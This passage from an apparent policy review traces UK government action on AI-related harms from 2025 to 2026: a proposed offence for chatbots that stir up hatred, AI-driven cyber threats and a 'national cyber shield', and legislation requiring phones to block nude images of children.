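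Hall proposed an offence based on the tool, as in the Computer Misuse Act. A person would be guilty of making, adapting or supplying the program, and prosecutors would not have to connect that person to any user. He first considered an offence covering programs that produce terrorist content, and found two problems. Terrorism law bans only a narrow range of propaganda, mainly statements that encourage attacks or support a banned organisation, and it would be very hard to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce exactly that. An offence that relied on the maker's intention could also be too broad, because English criminal law can treat virtual certainty as intention, and the developer of a general-purpose model may be virtually certain that one of its millions of users will get it to produce terrorist content.

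He therefore preferred an offence covering programs specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexual orientation. He thought this would catch most terrorist propaganda while reserving the terrorist label, and the years of supervision that come with it, for people who need them.

Hall himself gave reasons against creating new offences. He knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people. Many developers are abroad, beyond the reach of British police, and the threat of prosecution might drive researchers out of the country. AI output can also be a valuable form of expression. But he also recalled how slowly Parliament had responded to the internet, and argued that creating an offence would show technology companies that terrorist chatbots should not be publicly available. The one known case gives little support to this argument for acting early. Nobody had designed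 Sarai, a virtual girlfriend, to stir up hatred, so the proposed offence would not have applied to its maker.

In her 11 December reply, *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025) accepted that terrorism law is difficult to use against AI developers and others who work on a model before it reaches the public. She wrote that the Home Office was already considering legislation as part of wider plans on AI, and added, "I agree to include your recommendation in this work". She promised to consider the offence but did not name a bill or give a date.

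On 2 March 2026 ministers instead proposed a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them amend the Online Safety Act by regulation, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from criminal use of AI services. Hall responded a day later in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026). He noted that the power would not ban tools for making terrorist content and seemed to be for placing duties on companies that provide chatbots. He accepted that Acts of Parliament might be too slow for this technology. But MPs can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and he thought the safeguards were too weak. The wording was so broad that it might even let ministers create new crimes, and he asked them to rule that out.

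Jarvis did not mention AI when he explained a rise in the national terrorist threat level to the Commons on 14 May 2026, in *National security developments and the national threat level*. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which decides the level independently of ministers, had raised it on 30 April from "substantial" to "severe", meaning that an attack is highly likely in the next six months. Jarvis attributed the increase mainly to Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in Britain, and spoke of a recent stabbing attack on Jewish people in Golders Green, London. He also said that the government was working with technology companies and Ofcom on online content that radicalises people.

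### Cyber attacks and the "national cyber shield"

Jarvis changed his emphasis on cyber attacks within a few months. In his speech of 9 September 2025, *Working with partners to tackle cyber crime and fraud*, he said that a fifth of British businesses had suffered a cyber crime in the past year and cited the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, but did not mention AI. In December he mentioned AI only in the Arup story, and his plans dealt with hacking in general. He promised a national cyber action plan and said ministers were looking at a legal defence for researchers who risk prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act when they search for security flaws.

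By 22 April 2026 AI was one of Jarvis's main themes. He told CYBERUK in Glasgow that AI was automating attacks and finding flaws in critical systems faster than any human team could repair them (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). He was responding to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic, an American AI company, had revealed that month. In tests it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across the major operating systems. Human experts and automated tools had missed some of them for more than two decades. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic held the model back from public release. The government's AI Security Institute also tested it.

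Tugendhat had predicted at the same conference three years earlier that AI would automate the search for weaknesses, but he had no example. Mythos was a very strong example, but it came from a developer's tests, and Jarvis did not name an attack in which criminals or a hostile state had used AI in this way. He also said that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than twice as many as the year before, but he did not claim that AI explained the increase. Computer Weekly reported that most of these attacks came from hostile states, and that companies are most at risk when they fail to update their systems or use basic protections.

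Jarvis asked AI companies to develop defences jointly with the government, not just sell security software. They would build a system using the government's classified intelligence and the companies' engineers and speed. It would automatically find and fix flaws in the country's most important networks, faster than people could. Computer Weekly called this the "national cyber shield", a phrase that does not appear in the published speech.

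The idea makes sense as a response to Mythos, because defenders can use such a model to find the same flaws as attackers and may be able to repair them first. Repairing flaws is harder than finding them, because a change to the software that runs a power station or a hospital can stop it working. This is one reason operators are slow to install updates. Jarvis did not say who would own the system, whether operators would have to let it into their networks, or who would pay if an automatic repair went wrong.

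He gave no budget or completion date for the shield either, promising only to set out a formal agenda "in due course". The £90 million in his speech is separate from the shield and will mostly help small and medium-sized businesses with ordinary cyber security over three years, through existing schemes. Large organisations could sign a voluntary pledge to make security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service and require basic security certificates from their suppliers. The government had written to more than 180 leading companies about the pledge. The action plan was late. On 5 March Jarvis had told MPs that the government would launch it at CYBERUK, but in Glasgow he said it would come in the summer.

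Computer Weekly's report of the speech included no response from an AI company or an outside security expert. Jarvis mentioned that OpenAI was opening a permanent base in Britain, its first outside the United States, and that Anthropic was expanding there to make room for 800 employees. Both companies had announced these plans before he spoke, so the plans were not responses to his request. The week before the conference, the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform Britain's hacking laws, proposed a framework to protect security professionals from prosecution. Jarvis had raised the risk of prosecution in December but did not raise it again in Glasgow.

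## Blocking images on phones and a change of ministers, May to December 2026

Jess Phillips resigned as safeguarding minister on 12 May 2026, 13 days after the Crime and Policing Act became law. The Act created new offences for making or keeping tools for producing abuse images. Phillips resigned partly over a separate plan to put software on phones that would stop children taking naked pictures of themselves. The government needed either the cooperation of Apple and Google or a law to compel them to carry out this plan.

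### Phillips's resignation letter

Phillips told Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that she had presented solutions "over a year ago" and that the technology already existed. She wrote that it had taken her a year to get him to "agree to even threaten to legislate in this space", according to Holyrood's *Jess Phillips slams government 'inaction' on online safety in resignation letter* (2026). She had expected an announcement in March. Downing Street had since promised one for June, but she had "given up believing it". She asked how many children had gone without protection while the government "worried about tech bosses".

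The public record supports her dates. In April 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the Home Office was "developing options at pace" for safety controls in devices' operating systems, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Wednesday 30th April 2025* (2025). The government's December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, but ministers planned to achieve this by working with the companies.

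Phillips also said in an interview that Downing Street had stopped her from promising a law, though she thought Starmer was probably not involved (Baggs, Maitlis and Goodall, *Jess Phillips*, 2026). This is harder to check because it is her account of private conversations. She left at a bad moment for Starmer. PoliticsHome's *Jess Phillips Resigns As Home Office Minister* (2026) reported that 86 MPs had called for him to go, and that she was a close ally of Wes Streeting, a likely candidate to replace him. She denied that her resignation was part of a coordinated push.

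### Starmer's three-month deadline

Downing Street responded by making the announcement that Phillips no longer expected. On 8 June, at London Tech Week, Starmer gave technology companies three months to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their phones and tablets. If they did not, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives. "Nobody gets a free pass", he said in the government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* (2026). Google said it was working with British partners on "privacy-preserving solutions", according to Dawn's *Starmer tells tech firms to stop circulating nude images*.

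Opposition MPs thought this was still too weak. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the prime minister was begging companies to do something he could require by law, and said an upcoming by-election and a revolt by Labour MPs explained his sudden interest. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered for the government in the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 8th June 2026*, 2026). He said he was interested in the "pace of outcome" rather than the pace of legislation, and that talks had already led one major company to change its operating system in Britain before anywhere else. He also credited Phillips with leading on the issue, and said ministers were working with the Home Office so that a law would be ready if the companies failed to act.

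Narayan had a point about speed, since a company can update millions of phones within months, while the Crime and Policing Act took 15 months from announcement to royal assent. But from the spring of 2025 ministers could have drafted a bill while they negotiated, and Phillips complained that they had been unwilling even to threaten one.

### How blocking works on a child's phone

Device-level blocking uses a program on the phone to check a picture before the camera saves it, an app sends it or the screen shows it. The program, trained on many examples, estimates whether the picture contains nudity, and the phone blocks the picture if the program detects any. The government wanted companies to do this without collecting any data, so the phone would not report the child to anyone. The filter would be on by default, and adults could turn it off by proving their age.

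Apple had already done part of this earlier in 2026, when it introduced age checks for British iPhone users and switched on safety features for anyone it had not verified as over 18. These stopped a child from sending or receiving nude images through Apple's own messaging and video-call apps. They did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps, so a child could still take a nude picture and send it through one of those apps.

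Ministers relied heavily on an IWF statistic that 91% of child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained "self-generated" material, meaning images recorded without an abuser physically present. The IWF dislikes the term because children often make these images after someone has groomed or threatened them. Phillips's letter gave the figure as 91% of "online child sex abuse", and in September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs that it was 91% of images. Both overstated the statistic, which counts any report with at least one self-generated image. IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) shows that in 2025 self-generated material appeared in 85% of reports but made up only 25% of the criminal images and 45% of the videos.

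Those shares still come to 111,610 images and 28,666 videos in a year, so the case for blocking doesn't depend on the larger percentage. A British law would prevent only some of them, because the IWF also finds images of children who live abroad. Better evidence about Britain comes from Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025, though part of the rise may be because more children know about the service.

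The heads of the NCA and the National Police Chiefs' Council had also urged the government to restrict children's sharing of nude images, according to JURIST's *UK urges device controls to restrict children's access to nude images* (2026).

Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, objected that the plan could bring "population-wide ID checks" and that adults should not have to prove who they are to use an ordinary device (Euro Weekly News' *UK children's phones could soon scan and block nude pictures* (2026)). The government replied that the law would not affect adults who verified their age. In saying so it conceded part of her objection, since an adult who refused the check would keep a phone with a child's restrictions. But that adult could still use the phone for everything except nude images, and a company can check someone's age without seeing an identity document.

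Second-hand phones are a practical difficulty. Peter Fortune, for the Conservatives, told the Commons that 90% of 12-year-olds have a hand-me-down phone. The government said its plan covered existing devices as well as new ones, but that will not help if a parent passes on a phone that is still verified as an adult's.

### The September decision to legislate

Starmer had left office before his deadline passed. On 8 September Nandy, speaking for Andy Burnham's new government, told the Commons that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" to change their operating systems, including blocking nude images in some cases where they had previously only blurred them. She called this a step in the right direction that did not match the scale of the problem. She said the government would therefore legislate to require protections on devices, and would also require that apps used by children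 stop them from seeing or sharing nudity (Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026)).

Burnham said companies would have to prove that a user was an adult, rather than leaving children to protect themselves. The block must cover the camera and third-party apps, and parents should not have to switch anything on, under the principles in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

Phillips had wanted a commitment to legislate, and this was one, but ministers said they would reconsider whether a law was necessary if the companies introduced the protections themselves. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* noted that Nandy gave no date for the bill.

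The NSPCC, which had strongly supported the June plan, published an open letter to Apple and Google on 6 October from 106 MPs of several parties. The MPs asked the companies to act before the law forced them to, and argued that the coming ban on social media for under-16s would not cover private messaging. NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) estimated that police would have recorded 11,400 online child sexual abuse offences since the June deadline was set, or about 100 a day. Police had already recorded nearly 37,000 image offences in 2024/25, about the same daily rate, so the estimate shows a large and continuing problem but not an increase. It also doesn't show how many of the offences a nudity filter would have prevented.

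### Phillips's proposal for adults' devices

In November Phillips, by then a backbench MP, called for blocking on adults' devices as well. At the launch of a policy report in Parliament, she asked the government to require software that blocks child sexual abuse images, including live streams, on phones, tablets and laptops sold in Britain. Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, joined her. In March he had proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would introduce a similar requirement, beginning with phones and tablets (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

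This is much harder for the software than filtering a child's phone, where it can block all nudity, whoever is in the picture. Adults may lawfully take and view nude pictures of other adults, so a filter on their devices has to distinguish those from abuse images, which often means judging whether someone is under 18. The government's example of working technology, HarmBlock from the British company SafeToNet, may not judge age. The June announcement described it as stopping a picture if the camera "detects a child", but Muir, in *The evangelicals who want to control kids' mobile phones*, objected that the product is claimed to detect nudity, not age. He also criticised ministers for relying on a single provider.

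In principle, the wider proposal would do more against AI-generated material. A filter on a child's phone cannot stop someone else from using AI to alter an ordinary, clothed photograph of that child. Software on the offender's device could block the resulting image, because it checks what an image shows, however it was made.

Big Brother Watch called the proposal "experimental AI spyware" (*BBC*, 2026). Jack Coulson, its head of advocacy, said the software would inevitably censor some innocent family photos, might let technology companies use private pictures to train their AI models, and could later be used for wider surveillance. He wanted more money for targeted policing instead, and pointed to the NCA's concern that eight in ten offenders convicted of possessing abuse images avoid prison.

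John Tanagho of the anti-trafficking organisation International Justice Mission argued that the tools could work without sending reports elsewhere or weakening encryption, though he accepted that they would not block everything, according to News Made Clear's *Jess Phillips calls for devices to block child sexual abuse images* (2026). If the software works as he described, his argument is a good answer to the worry about AI training, since nobody else receives the pictures. It is weaker on future surveillance, because a later government could require the same software to send reports.

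Tanagho's design also does little to answer Coulson's point about policing, because a device that blocks an image without reporting it gives the police no lead on the person who tried to view it. Campaigners could reasonably reply that preventing new images would leave the police with fewer cases, but the lack of reporting that denies them leads is also what protects users' privacy.

False positives are probably the most serious problem for the adult version. If the software wrongly blocked one innocent picture in 10,000, phones holding 5,000 pictures each would average one mistake for every two phones. Most parents would probably tolerate that rate on a child's phone, where the filter is meant to be overcautious, but adults would be less forgiving if they could not turn it off. Published error rates from independent tests would make the campaigners' case much stronger.

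A government spokesperson at first avoided the question, answering Phillips by pointing to the existing plans for under-18s. On 1 December, however, Nandy said ministers were considering requiring abuse-blocking software on all smartphones, which about 50 Labour MPs reportedly wanted (Lynch (2026), in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*).

### Who speaks for the government on AI

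Nandy leads on phones because Burnham abolished the technology department in July. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), online safety went to her enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the business department. Narayan became minister for AI, working in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and now attends Cabinet.

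Nandy's department also announced new Ofcom rules on 16 November. Pornography sites must use hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known abuse images. Other platforms must use it to find terrorist material. Services must also ban users who share abuse images. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, presented the rules in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Like the phone scans at the border, hash matching misses newly generated images. The IWF said the rules also made services responsible for acting against unknown material.

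Narayan took over much of the subject of cyber attacks, which Dan Jarvis had raised at CYBERUK in April. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement on 12 October, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot schemes had used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 government departments. He announced an urgent extension. The pilots resemble the automatic repair system that Jarvis had described, but they cover the government's own code rather than power stations or hospitals. The total doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were serious.

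Narayan's other measures were at an earlier stage. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. Such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, that could require operators of essential services to report near misses involving AI. Narayan told AI companies that they should not release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he announced no power to stop them.

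Three weeks later he called a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and said public bodies and companies were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*).

### What stayed with the Home Office

Home Office ministers have played a smaller part in these announcements. Shabana Mahmood, who kept her post as Home Secretary under Burnham, said in June that technology companies had a "moral duty" to make nude images impossible for children, and that the government would legislate if they failed. Satvir Kaur, the safeguarding minister, said in September that the government would "not row back" on that ambition. Neither mentioned AI in those statements. Angela Eagle became security minister four days after Starmer set his deadline and left seven weeks before it expired, so she was not in the post for either decision.

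Jarvis, who both preceded and succeeded her, still has to deliver the overdue National Cyber Action Plan, which Narayan described in October as "upcoming". The plan is to call on every organisation and business to improve its defences. The work on AI agents involves the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and Nandy's department, and Narayan did not name the Home Office among those drawing up the plans.

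The Home Office shares the work on blocking images on phones, and its officials joined Nandy's in the talks with Apple and Google over the summer. It remains responsible for fraud, oversight of the NCA and counter-terrorism law, including Jonathan Hall's proposed offence for chatbots that stir up hatred. It is also responsible for the new offences covering AI tools, including when they take effect in England and Wales.
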